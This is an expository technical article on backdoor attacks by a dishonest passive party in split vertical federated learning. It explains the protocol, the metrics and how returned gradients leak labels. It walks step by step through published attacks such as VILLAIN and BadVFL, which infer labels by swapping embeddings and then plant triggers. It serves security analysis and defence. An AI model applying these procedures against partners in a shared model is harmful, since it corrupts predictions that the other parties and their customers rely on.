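# Threat models for backdoor attacks by one party in split vertical federated learning

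## How split vertical federated learning works and what a backdoor in it is

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. In vertical federated learning, the parties are usually organisations with different information about the same people, such as a bank with their loan records and a shop with their purchase records. A model trained on both sets of records might predict better than a model trained on either, but privacy law or commercial caution prevents the organisations from combining them. Split vertical federated learning avoids the need to combine records by dividing a neural network among the organisations. Each runs its own part on its own records and passes on only the numerical output.

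It is unclear how much companies use the method. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), a survey with three authors from the Chinese bank WeBank, reported strong growth in commercial projects. It gave as an example the risk models that WeBank built with an invoice agency. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) still described real-world deployment as limited.

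*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the benchmark BVBench, illustrates the setting with an insurer that wants to predict the underwriting risk of people who apply for a policy. The insurer knows the risk classes of past customers, which serve as labels, but knows little about their health. A maker of wearable devices has their activity data, and a healthcare centre has their medical records. The insurer is the active party, which holds the labels and runs the training. The wearable maker and the healthcare centre are passive parties, which contribute features and have no labels. Suppose the model sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk, and the wearable maker is dishonest.

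### One training step

The insurer defines the task, recruits the two partners and negotiates with them over payment, the design of the networks, and a commitment to take part in prediction as well as training. The three then use private set intersection to find the customers they share. This cryptographic protocol finds the entries common to several lists without disclosing the other entries. As Liu and colleagues point out, it still discloses the common entries. The wearable maker therefore learns which of its users are in the training data, though not which risk class the insurer has recorded for them.

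The wearable maker is party 1 and the healthcare centre is party 2. Party $k$ holds features $x_k$ about one customer and has a bottom model $f_k$ with adjustable parameters $\theta_k$. The insurer has the top model $g$ with parameters $\psi$. One step of training runs as follows.

1. The insurer picks a batch of sample IDs and sends the list to both passive parties.
2. Each passive party looks up its records for those IDs and computes an embedding for each customer, $e_k = f_k(x_k)$, which it sends to the insurer.
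3. The insurer joins the embeddings end to end and feeds them to the top model, which outputs a prediction $\hat{y} = g(e_1, e_2)$.
4. The insurer compares the prediction with the true label $y$ through a loss $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and adjusts $\psi$ to make the loss smaller.
5. It sends each passive party the returned gradient $\partial \ell / \partial e_k$, which has one entry for every number in the embedding and gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number moved.
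6. Each passive party carries the calculation on into its own network by the chain rule and updates its bottom model:

$$\nabla_{\theta_k}\ell = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_{i,k}}\,\frac{\partial e_{i,k}}{\partial \theta_k}, \qquad \theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\ell .$$

Here $i$ runs over the customers in the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the adjustment. The parties repeat this until the model stops improving or they reach an agreed number of passes through the data.

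For the tabular datasets in BVBench, Zhao and colleagues use batches of 128 samples and embeddings of 100 numbers, so a passive party sends 12,800 numbers per step and gets 12,800 gradient values back. None of these numbers is a raw record or a label, although a passive party can often work out labels from the gradients. Nothing in the six steps proves to the insurer that $e_1$ is the output of an honest bottom model on real activity data.

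In what Liu and colleagues call the basic protocol, the parties keep their data and models local and exchange embeddings and gradients unencrypted. Stricter protocols encrypt the exchange, or the whole training process, which takes more computing time.

### One prediction

When a new applicant arrives, the insurer sends the applicant's ID to both partners, each partner returns an embedding, and the top model outputs a risk class. The applicant has no label yet, so no loss or gradient is computed.

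Usually no party can run the trained model alone, because each has only its own part of it. The insurer must go back to the wearable maker for every applicant, for as long as it uses the model. This dependence is the most useful property for an attacker, because the party that tampered with the training also supplies part of the input to every later prediction. Some methods remove the dependence by training a separate model to imitate the joint one, so that the active party can predict without its partners.

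### Two ways in which the designs differ

An active party may have features of its own or only labels. If the insurer also uses its application forms, it runs a third bottom model and the prediction becomes $g(e_1, e_2, e_3)$. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) assumes a server that has only labels. (An unrelated attack by Xuan and colleagues has the same name.) The wearable maker's attack is easier when the insurer has no features, because all of the top model's inputs then come from passive parties and the attacker supplies a larger share of them.

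The other difference is whether the top model learns. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, *splitVFL* has a trainable top model, while *aggVFL* combines what the parties send with a fixed function, such as adding up their scores for each class. A subscript c marks the variants in which the active party has no features, so BadVFL (Naseri et al.), whose server has none, uses splitVFL$_c$. If the top model just sums class scores, a party can force a prediction of "low risk" by sending a large enough score for that class, without tampering with training, provided it knows which position in the vector stands for the class. If the top model is trainable, the attacker does not know in advance how it will respond to the values it receives, so the attacker has to train the network to respond as it wants.

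### What makes it a backdoor

Say the wearable maker wants to be able to get any applicant it chooses into the low-risk class. That class is the target class $t$. The signal it will use is the trigger, a change to the applicant's activity data or directly to the embedding; write $\tilde{e}_1$ for the embedding that carries it. The network has a backdoor if two things hold. When the wearable maker sends its ordinary embedding, predictions are about as accurate as they would be after honest training. When it sends the triggered one, the result is the target class, whatever the other parties report:

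$$g(\tilde{e}_1, e_2, e_3) = t .$$

Zhao and colleagues add that the active party should not notice the attack, which is more a condition for its success than part of the definition of a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues write the two conditions as a single training objective over a clean set $D_{cln}$ of $N_{cln}$ samples and a poisoned set $D_{poi}$ of $N_{poi}$ samples:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \frac{1}{N_{cln}} \sum_{i \in D_{cln}} \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{poi}} \sum_{i \in D_{poi}} \ell(\hat{y}_i, t)$$

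where $\Theta$ stands for the parameters of all the parties together. The left-hand sum is ordinary learning, and the right-hand sum rewards the network for answering $t$ on triggered samples.

This formula describes the attacker's goal, but the wearable maker cannot minimise it directly, because the maker controls only $\theta_1$ in $\Theta$ and the insurer computes the loss. The insurer also compares every sample with its true label $y_i$, never with $t$, so the attacker has to get the effect of the right-hand sum by altering inputs alone (a clean-label attack). The formula also weights the two averages equally, whereas ordinary training weights every sample equally, so at a poisoning rate of 1% the altered samples make up only about 1% of the terms in the loss.

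Some authors use "backdoor" more loosely. In their survey, Liu and colleagues apply it both to attacks that simply make the model worse and to a technique by Pang and colleagues that leaves training alone and searches, at prediction time, for inputs that override every other party's. In the narrower, more common usage, neither is a backdoor, because neither trains a hidden rule into the model.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) observed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that a backdoor whose trigger the attacker must insert into the input by hand is strictly weaker than an attack that only alters the input, because it requires interference in both training and prediction. The wearable maker, which will alter its embedding at prediction time anyway, would probably still interfere with training because it does not have the top model. It can pick a trained-in trigger beforehand,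 whereas finding an overriding input after training takes access to the top model or some other way of learning how that model responds. Liu and colleagues, for example, list a few samples of another party's data as a requirement of Pang's technique.

### How researchers score an attack

Each of the two conditions has its own metric. Main-task accuracy (MTA) is the model's performance on unmodified test samples. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test samples that the model assigns to the target class. Both metrics have several versions, and the choice of version can change the result substantially.

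Zhao and colleagues report macro-F1 as MTA. The F1 score of a class combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's true members that the model identifies. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes. Suppose 80% of the insurer's test customers are low risk. A useless model that predicts "low" for every customer has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of about 30%.

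For ASR they likewise take the success rate within each true class and average over all $C$ classes:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c} \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{x \in D_c} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\text{prediction for triggered } x = t\,\right]$$

where $D_c$ is the set of test samples whose true class is $c$. The sum includes the target class itself, whose members a good model assigns to $t$ with or without a trigger. A trigger that does nothing at all therefore scores about $1/C$, which is 33% for the insurer's three classes and 50% for a yes-or-no task. If one pools all test customers instead of averaging by class, the same dead trigger scores 80% when low risk is the target. If one leaves out customers who are truly low risk, it scores close to zero. An ASR means little until one knows which customers went into it and how often the model would have predicted the target class anyway.

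### Why threat models from horizontal federated learning do not carry over

Most of the older work on backdoors concerns horizontal federated learning, in which the participants hold the same kind of data about different people. The usual example is smartphones jointly training a keyboard's word predictor. In the standard procedure, as described in *Beyond Corner Patches (2026)*, a server sends the current model to selected clients, each client trains it on its own labelled examples, and the server averages the results.

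In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a dishonest client controls its training data, its training procedure and the weights it submits, and it can change tactics from round to round. It trains a copy of the model that contains the backdoor, then scales up its submission so that the average is close to that copy. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, this method needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while poisoning the data alone needed 400. More recent work assumes much the same attacker. In *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for horizontal attacks, the attacker can control 10% of the clients, rewrite the training objective on each of them and poison 20 of the 64 examples in every batch.

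| | Horizontal | Split vertical |
|---|---|---|
| A participant holds | all features and the labels of its own people | some features of everyone, no labels (passive party) |
| It receives | the whole current model | gradients for its own embeddings |
| It sends | model parameters | embeddings |
| It takes part | in rounds for which the server selects it | in every training step and every prediction |
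| Who can run the finished model | each participant alone | all parties together |
| Typical participants | up to millions of devices, or some organisations | a few organisations |

The wearable maker can use hardly any of that attacker's methods. Naseri and colleagues stress that a passive party cannot pair a triggered input with a false label, or alter other parties' features or the loss function. The parties also don't average whole models, so the wearable maker has no average to take over, and it cannot run the complete network on its own to see whether the backdoor works.

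But the wearable maker takes part in every prediction, so it can send the trigger whenever it wants. An attacker in horizontal federated learning depends on the trigger appearing in the input to someone else's copy of the model, which is one reason Bagdasaryan and colleagues favoured triggers that occur naturally, such as cars with a racing stripe.

The insurer, as the defender, also reads every embedding it receives, whereas horizontal systems often hide individual submissions from the server to protect privacy. However, a horizontal server can drop a suspicious client and carry on, while an insurer that expels the wearable maker will typically have to rebuild the system, as Zhao and colleagues note.

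Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that with millions of phones, nobody can rule out that some are malicious. That argument for assuming an attacker exists does not transfer at all to vertical federated learning, where the parties might be three companies under contract. Liu and colleagues expect partners from different industries to be more inclined to cooperate than to compete. A threat model here should therefore explain why a known business partner would cheat, or who might have broken into its systems.

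### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states the conditions under which an attack is meant to work. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Naseri et al. and Zhao et al. also describe their attackers by the last three. In the vertical setting, it helps to separate six things.

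*Position* is the attacker's role (a passive party, the active party, or several parties acting together) and how much of the top model's input the attacker supplies. The *goal* is the target class or classes and the loss of main-task accuracy the attacker can tolerate. *Knowledge* is what the attacker has beyond its own features and the messages it receives, most importantly auxiliary data, which are labelled examples from outside the protocol. *Capability* is what the attacker can alter, from its own features to the embeddings it sends.

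*Timing* is when the attacker must act and when it must start to break the protocol. A party that follows the protocol while analysing everything it legitimately receives is honest-but-curious. The wearable maker can remain honest-but-curious while it works out labels, but it becomes malicious in the technical sense when it alters its first sample. The *defender's view* is what the active party can see and change, plus any other information it has, such as a set of embeddings it knows to be clean.

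## What a passive party sees during training and prediction

Before training begins, the wearable maker knows which of its users are in the training data and whatever the insurer told it during negotiations. After that, the insurer sends it only lists of customer IDs and returned gradients. It can store all of these alongside its own records and still be honest-but-curious.

| | During training | At prediction |
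|---|---|---|
| Customer IDs | a list for every batch | the ID of every applicant |
| Own features, bottom model and embeddings | yes | yes |
| Returned gradients | one per customer in every pass through the data | none |
| Labels | no | no (none exists yet) |
| Loss | no | none |
| Weights of the top model | no | no |
| Other parties' features, models and embeddings | no | no |
| The model's prediction | no | not from the protocol, but sometimes by another route |

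This is the view in the basic protocol, where the parties exchange embeddings and gradients unencrypted. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives its attacker much the same view. The attacker knows the IDs in each batch but cannot change them, and it has no access to the labels, the top model or the other parties' models. *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (Xuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) limits its BadVFL attacker to its own data and the gradients returned for that data.

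It is less clear how much the attacker knows about the top model's structure. Bai and colleagues assume that it doesn't know how many inputs the top model has. But in the workflow that Zhao and colleagues describe, the parties agree on model architectures before training starts, so the attacker might well know the number and size of the layers, though it would not know the weights.

The IDs let the wearable maker match every gradient to the right customer. Each customer normally comes up once per epoch, or full pass through the training data. Xuan and colleagues trained their image models for 200 epochs. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images, so their passive party received about 10 million gradient vectors, 200 for each image. The networks change between epochs, so the 200 vectors for an image are not repeated measurements of the same quantity.

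A passive party can also record its own embeddings, which can reveal information about the labels. The labels shape the gradients that train the party's bottom model, so if training goes well, the model starts to give customers of the same class similar embeddings. Zhao and colleagues compare published attacks, six of which infer labels. Three of these use gradients, including VILLAIN and BadVFL (Xuan et al.), and the other three use embeddings.

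### Why the returned gradient carries label information

The insurer keeps the labels and the loss, but it sends out the derivative of the loss, and the label is part of that derivative. The simplest case to work through is a top model with a single linear layer. It computes one score for each class,

$$z = \sum_k W_k e_k + b ,$$

where $W_k$ has one row per class and one column for each number in party $k$'s embedding, and $b$ is a constant vector. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

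$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_c \exp(z_c)} .$$

Write the label as a vector $y$ with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 everywhere else. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class:

$$\ell = -\sum_j y_j \log p_j = -\sum_j y_j z_j + \log \sum_c \exp(z_c) .$$

Differentiating with respect to one score gives $-y_j$ from the first term and $p_j$ from the second, so $\partial \ell / \partial z = p - y$. The embedding $e_k$ affects the loss only through the scores, and $\partial z / \partial e_k = W_k$. By the chain rule,

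$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_k} = W_k^{\top}(p - y) .$$

The matrix $W_k$ is the same for every customer in the batch. The other factor, $p - y$, is the model's prediction for this customer minus the customer's true label.

Take a task with two classes, let $W_k$ be the identity matrix (so that the two numbers in the embedding count directly as class scores), and suppose the model currently outputs $p = (0.7, 0.3)$ for two different customers. If the first customer belongs to class 1, the returned gradient is

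$$(0.7, 0.3) - (1, 0) = (-0.3,\; 0.3) .$$

If the second belongs to class 2, it is

$$(0.7, 0.3) - (0, 1) = (0.7,\; -0.7) .$$

The model made the same prediction for both, yet the gradients point in opposite directions.

This also holds when $W_k$ is not the identity. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the two rows of $W_k$. The gradient is $-p_2(w_1 - w_2)$ for a customer in class 1 and $p_1(w_1 - w_2)$ for a customer in class 2. All the gradients in a batch therefore lie on a single line through zero, with one class on each side of zero. This is true whether the embedding has two numbers or 100, and the wearable maker can see the line without knowing $W_k$. The exception is when the two rows are equal, in which case the wearable maker's embedding has no effect on the result.

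This lets the wearable maker separate customers into two groups, but not tell which group is low risk. The gradients would be exactly the same if the insurer swapped class 1 and class 2 throughout, along with their rows in the top model. To identify the low-risk group, the attacker needs information from outside the exchange, such as the class of one customer. Bai and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues both assume the attacker already knows one customer's class.

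The gradients differ in length too. In the example, the second is more than twice as long as the first because the model gave class 1 the higher probability, so its error was larger for the customer in class 2. If most of the insurer's customers are low risk, the model will probably give "low" the higher probability early in training, and the rarer class will tend to produce the longer gradients. For two-class tasks, the survey by Liu and colleagues lists one attack that infers labels from gradient length and another that uses gradient direction, and notes that both can work even when the top model is a neural network.

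### When the top model only adds up scores

In the aggVFL design, which has no trainable top model, $W_k$ is the identity and the parties know it. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* that seeing the gradient in this case is equivalent to seeing the label. The gradient is $p - y$, and its only negative entry is the one for the true class. If the insurer's model gives a customer probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for low, medium and high risk, and the customer is in fact medium risk, the gradient is $(0.6, -0.7, 0.1)$. The negative second entry identifies the label as medium risk.

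The wearable maker can also add 1 to the negative entry to get $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the joint model's full prediction for that customer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the middle number. (If the insurer averages the loss over the batch, the wearable maker first multiplies the gradients by the batch size, which it knows.) The logarithms of the probabilities equal the summed class scores up to a constant, so the wearable maker can subtract its own scores to get the other parties' combined scores up to a constant. In this design it can work out the labels, the loss and the predictions on training customers, although the insurer never sends any of them.

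A trainable top model prevents this direct reading because the attacker no longer knows $W_k$ and the signs of the entries no longer correspond to classes. At best, the attacker can still sort the customers into groups.

### More classes and deeper top models

Xuan and colleagues explain their attack with a linear top model as well, but their equation for the gradient is simpler than the one above. In their equation, a sample of class $c$ returns $w_c$, the row of the top model that belongs to its class. The full expression is

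$$W_k^{\top}(p - y) = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_c .$$

This version drops the first term, which depends on the prediction, and has the opposite sign. It is the derivative of the score for class $c$, not of the loss. In the two-class example, it would give $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are at right angles, whereas the real gradients point in opposite directions.

For two classes, the simplification does not harm the argument, because the real gradients separate the classes even better. It is more misleading about the gradient's size. The equation gives every sample of a class the same gradient, however well the model has learned it, but the real gradient shrinks towards zero as the prediction improves. At $p = (0.99, 0.01)$, the gradient for a class 1 customer is only $(-0.01, 0.01)$. Its direction is the same as before, but a small amount of noise would be enough to hide it, and the insurer can add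 noise on purpose.

With three or more classes, gradients from the same class also stop being parallel. Two high-risk customers have the same label, but if the model predicts low risk for one and medium risk for the other, their gradients point in different directions. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare directions, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and $-1$ for opposite ones. When $W_k$ is the identity, the formula implies that two customers of the same class always have a similarity of at least 0.5 and two customers of different classes at most 0.5, so 0.5 is still a boundary between same-class and different-class pairs. A trained $W_k$ changes these angles, so a clean boundary is no longer guaranteed.

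Hidden layers in the top model add a further complication. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_k} = J_k^{\top}(p - y) ,$$

where $J_k$ contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to party $k$'s embedding. In a linear model $J_k$ is just $W_k$. In a deeper one it varies from customer to customer and depends on the embeddings of all the parties, including those the attacker can't see. Two low-risk customers with very different medical records might then return gradients that have little in common. If the top model is close to linear over most of the data, the groups will still be visible, but the attacker has no way to check that from its side.

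Xuan and colleagues tested this by giving the top model one, two and three hidden layers. Depth made no significant difference to their attack on a dataset of breast tissue images and one of film reviews. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack became less effective as the network got deeper, which they attribute to the attacker picking samples of the wrong class. The two datasets on which the attack held up are both two-class tasks, which fits the geometry above, though four datasets are too few to settle it. They also argue that a top model need not be complex because it only combines features and classifies. That may be true of many systems, but the insurer largely chooses the top model, so an attacker that depends on a shallow one is assuming that the insurer chose one.

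### What is visible at prediction time

Each request identifies the applicant, so the wearable maker can send the trigger for one person and ordinary embeddings for everyone else. It receives no gradient in return, so it can't learn from the exchange itself how the model responded.

The insurer will also want to test the model on customers whose labels it kept out of training. The passive party receives no gradient for those requests either. If it keeps a complete log, it can tell that any ID for which it has never received a gradient belongs to a test customer or a new applicant. It can't tell the two apart from the messages alone, but requests that arrive before the system goes live are presumably tests, and a cautious attacker would answer them honestly.

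The papers are not entirely consistent on whether the attacker ever learns the prediction. Bai and colleagues write in their protocol description that the server may not return it to the participants. In their threat model, however, the server may return predicted labels to "users", and they conclude that the attacker can check how well its backdoor works. This conclusion requires the attacker to be a user as well as a participant, or to know a user.

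Zhao and colleagues are stricter about access to the top model's posterior, meaning its vector of class probabilities. They say such access is "in direct conflict" with vertical federated learning, because passive parties have no access to the top model. They count this against HijackVFL, which needs the posterior in two of its three variants. But the practical attack workflow they propose has the attacker send triggered queries after deployment and observe the responses to find out which class each trigger leads to.

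The two positions are compatible if "responses" means decisions and not probabilities. An applicant learns whether the insurer offered a policy and at what price. The wearable maker could have a few employees apply, send the trigger for some of them, and compare the offers. This would be slow, each application would yield one coarse observation, and the insurer's other rules might make it harder to infer the risk class from the offer. The wearable maker could probably still learn that a certain trigger leads to a "low risk" classification, but it could not tune a trigger numerically, for which it would want the probabilities for many queries.

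How visible the decisions are depends on the business. Bai and colleagues mention online advertising, where an advertising company works with social media platforms to choose which ads to recommend. A platform that displays the chosen ads sees every decision, but a hospital that contributes to an insurer's model may never learn what the insurer decided about an applicant. It therefore seems reasonable for a threat model to assume that the attacker sees some final decisions, provided it specifies how. Assuming that the attacker sees the probabilities requires a more specific reason, such as a contract under which the partners share scores.

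### What encryption hides

The survey by Liu and colleagues ranks protocols on four levels by what they expose, not counting relaxed versions in which the labels or the models are not private.

| Protocol | What the passive party sees during training |
|---|---|
| Basic | one gradient per customer, for its embedding |
| Standard | one gradient per batch, for the weights of its bottom model |
| Enhanced | nothing until it receives its trained bottom model |
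| Strict | nothing, and the trained model stays protected too; only final predictions come out |

The standard level typically uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the version that Liu, Zou and colleagues set out, a trusted third party creates the keys and gives everyone the public one. The wearable maker encrypts its outputs and sends them to the insurer, which computes the gradients under encryption and returns the encrypted gradients. The wearable maker then applies its part of the chain rule to the encrypted values, adds a random mask, and sends the result to the third party, which can decrypt it but can't read what is under the mask. After removing the mask, the wearable maker has a gradient for its own weights that combines all the customers in the batch.

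The gradients for individual customers are hidden inside that total, but the wearable maker knows a good deal about how the total came about. Suppose the last layer of its bottom model turns $M$ numbers, $a_i$, into the output for customer $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient that the insurer would have returned for that customer in the basic protocol. The gradient for the weights of the last layer is

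$$Q = \sum_i g_i\, a_i^{\top} .$$

The wearable maker sees $Q$ and knows every $a_i$. Only the $g_i$ are missing, and they are the solution of a set of linear equations. Say there are two customers, with $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (1, 1)$, and their hidden gradients are the ones from the earlier example. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.7 \\ -0.4 & -0.7 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The second column is $g_2 = (0.7, -0.7)$, and subtracting it from the first gives $g_1 = (-0.3, 0.3)$, so encryption has hidden nothing in this case.

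Liu, Zou and colleagues proved that this works whenever the vectors $a_i$ are linearly independent, which requires the batch to be no larger than $M$. For larger batches, the equations have many solutions. The attacker can then guess the labels and the other party's outputs, compute the batch gradient the guess would produce, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the real one. They report that this recovered over 90% of the labels without auxiliary data.

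These results are for a top model that adds up class scores and applies softmax. The linear equations don't depend on that choice, so if the batch is small enough, a passive party could also recover the individual gradients under a trainable top model. As in the basic protocol, it could then group the samples by class but not tell which class each group was. The matching method is harder to transfer because the attacker would have to guess the top model as well. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists one attack of this kind against a trainable top model, and it requires the attacker to know how common each class is.

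At the enhanced level, the passive party has nothing to analyse until training ends. It can then look for clusters in the outputs of its finished bottom model, but that is too late to choose which samples to poison, unless the parties later retrain the model on the same customers.

Whether the published attacks apply to real systems depends on which level those systems use. VILLAIN and BadVFL (Xuan et al.) both need a readable gradient for each sample, which only the basic protocol provides directly. Liu, Zou and colleagues, several of whom worked at WeBank, describe the encrypted setting as in line with real projects and give WeBank's open-source framework FATE as an example. *HashVFL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues) also states that existing industrial frameworks use techniques such as homomorphic encryption. If this is right, many attack papers assume that a passive party sees information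 it wouldn't see in such a system.

Common homomorphic encryption schemes handle additions well but not the non-linear steps inside a deep network, so they suit designs that add up scores much better than designs with a deep top model. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) describes training a network as large as ResNet-18, a standard image model, as infeasible until now when the entire computation runs under secure multiparty computation, a family of methods for computing jointly on secret inputs. The paper's own solution leaves the bottom models in plaintext. Each client receives a batch gradient with noise added to protect privacy, estimates the gradients of individual samples from it and uses them in plaintext. The passive party needs some gradient signal to train its bottom model, so even this much more protective design gives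 it a noisy version of that signal.

Hiding the gradients would not stop every attack either. Liu, Zou and colleagues showed that a passive party can plant a backdoor by replacing encrypted messages that it cannot read. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses no gradients from the server. Encryption can also hinder the defender, because an insurer that receives only encrypted embeddings can't inspect them for triggers.

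## How much the attacker knows about the labels

The wearable maker can't change the insurer's labels, so it has to put its trigger into the records of customers who are already labeled low risk. The network then learns to associate the trigger with that label. If the maker picked customers at random, the trigger would appear in all three classes in their usual proportions, and the network would not learn to associate it with any one of them.

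The maker therefore has to find training customers who share a class, and it has to know that this class is the one it wants. Gradients can help it group the customers but can't be used to identify the class, so published attacks assume that the attacker knows something about the labels from outside the protocol. How much they assume varies a good deal.

### A scale of assumptions

The least informed attacker doesn't know what the model predicts, how many classes there are or which class each customer belongs to. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* that their attack, LFBA, works without this knowledge, but Zhao and colleagues dispute this.

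VILLAIN and BadVFL (Xuan et al.) need only one training sample that the attacker knows is in the target class. According to Zhao and colleagues, BackSplitVFL and LMP need several such samples and include no method for inferring more. Two other attacks in their comparison, PMP and BAEVFL, also need target-class knowledge.

Other attacks, of which BadVFL (Naseri et al.) is the best known, use auxiliary data from more than one class. If the data covers every class, the attacker effectively has what Zhao and colleagues call the full label space. They use that term both for having labelled samples of all classes and for knowing only the number of classes.

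The last assumption, access to the model's output probabilities, doesn't follow from the others, since a party could know the classes of a thousand customers without seeing any probabilities. One variant of HijackVFL needs only the probabilities, another needs both the probabilities and target-class knowledge, and a third needs the full label space but not the probabilities. The attacker uses the probabilities to infer labels and tune its trigger.

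| Assumption | What the wearable maker would have | Attacks that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| No task knowledge | its own records and the protocol's messages | LFBA, according to Shen and colleagues |
| One sample of the target class | one customer it knows to be low risk | VILLAIN, BadVFL (Xuan et al.) |
| A small auxiliary set | several low-risk customers, or a few customers from some of the classes | BackSplitVFL, LMP, BadVFL (Naseri et al.) in one experiment |
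| Full label space | the number of classes, or labelled customers from each | BadVFL (Naseri et al.) in its main experiments, one variant of HijackVFL |
| Output probabilities | the insurer's class probabilities for its queries | two variants of HijackVFL |

Knowing the label of one sample is not enough for a poisoning attack. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an attacker must alter 500 samples in a dataset of 50,000, so most of these attacks include a way to infer many probable labels from a few known ones.

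### Comparing gradients with one known sample

Suppose the wearable maker knows that customer A is low risk. In each batch, BadVFL (Xuan et al.) looks for other customers whose returned gradients point in the same direction as A's.

1. The attacker picks five customers at random and submits A's features in place of theirs.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each gradient it gets back and A's own gradient.
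3. If the similarity is above 0.6, it counts the customer as low risk.

The attacker repeats this until it has found enough customers or has been through the whole training set.

In step 1, the wearable maker substitutes the same embedding for all five customers so that its own data no longer contribute to the differences between the gradients. The label and the other parties' data still contribute to those differences.

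Xuan and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 by experiment. On ImageNet, raising it towards 0.6 made the attack more effective because fewer wrong samples passed the threshold.

The search is fairly slow. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the attacker has to examine about 5,000 images to find 500 from the target class, even if it misses none. It examines five images per batch, so this takes about 1,000 batches, and a rarer target class would take longer. Most of the images that Xuan and colleagues found belonged to the target class. When the target was "cat", the method also selected some dogs, which they attributed to the two animals having similar features.

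The paper describes its attacker as strictly following the protocol, but a party that submits customer A's record under five other customers' IDs breaks the protocol before it plants any trigger. The attack needs very little knowledge of the labels partly because the paper assumes that the attacker is willing to send false data to learn more about them.

### Swapping embeddings

VILLAIN also starts from one known target sample and also sends its embedding in place of other customers' embeddings. It then looks at the length of the returned gradient instead of its direction. When customer $i$ first comes up, the attacker sends the true embedding and records the gradient $g_i$. The next time, it sends the embedding of customer A and records the new gradient $\hat{g}_i$. It takes customer $i$ to be in the target class if

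$$\frac{\lVert \hat{g}_i \rVert_2}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2} \le \theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert g_i \rVert_2 \le \mu ,$$

where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds. If customer $i$ is low risk, as A is, the swap should do little harm to the prediction, so the loss and the gradient stay small. If customer $i$ is high risk, A's embedding pulls the prediction towards the wrong class and the gradient grows.

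A small example shows why the attack needs both conditions. It has two classes, low and high risk, and a top model that adds the two parties' embeddings to get the class scores. The length of the gradient is then proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class. Customer A's embedding is $(2, 0)$. Customers B and D both have the embeddings $(1.5, 0)$ from the wearable maker and $(1, 0)$ from the healthcare centre, so the model predicts low risk for both, which is correct for B but wrong for D. Customer C is high risk, with embeddings $(0, 1.5)$ and $(0, 1)$.

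| Customer | True class | Wrong-class probability before the swap | After the swap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | low | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.6 |
| C | high | 0.076 | 0.731 | 9.6 |
| D | high | 0.924 | 0.953 | 1.03 |

With $\theta$ set to 2, the first condition correctly accepts B and rejects C, but it also accepts D. The model was already wrong about D, so the swap could hardly make its prediction worse. The second condition excludes D because its original gradient was too long. Bai and colleagues set $\mu$ from the average length of the gradients and wait several epochs before swapping because the gradients are unstable at first.

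The direction of a gradient can carry information about the label, although they argue that only its length does. The gradients of a two-class linear model point in opposite directions for the two classes, and BadVFL (Xuan et al.) gets most of its labels from direction.

Testing every sample would be slow and disturb the training, so the attacker in VILLAIN also trains a small classifier on its own embeddings to pick out samples likely to have the target label. For CIFAR-10, it tests 14 images in each batch of 128 and uses the results to help retrain the classifier. Once the attacker has found some target samples, it varies the embedding it swaps in, because a server might notice a repeated vector.

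In the two-party setting on CIFAR-10, 96.08% of the images that VILLAIN picked out belonged to the target class. Two earlier methods, which rely on a classifier alone, reached 68.12% and 76.35% in the same test, and random guessing would give about 10%. These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many target images each method missed, but missed images matter little to an attacker who wants to poison only 1% of the data.

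When Bai and colleagues added parties, precision fell to 91.17% with four, 72.31% with eight and 65.39% with sixteen. This is to be expected, because each party then has less of the image to train its classifier on, and a swapped embedding makes up less of the top model's input. The inference also lowered the shared model's accuracy, even with no trigger planted, from 79.26% to 78.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.07% to 59.35% on CINIC-10, a larger image dataset.

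### Training a substitute for the top model

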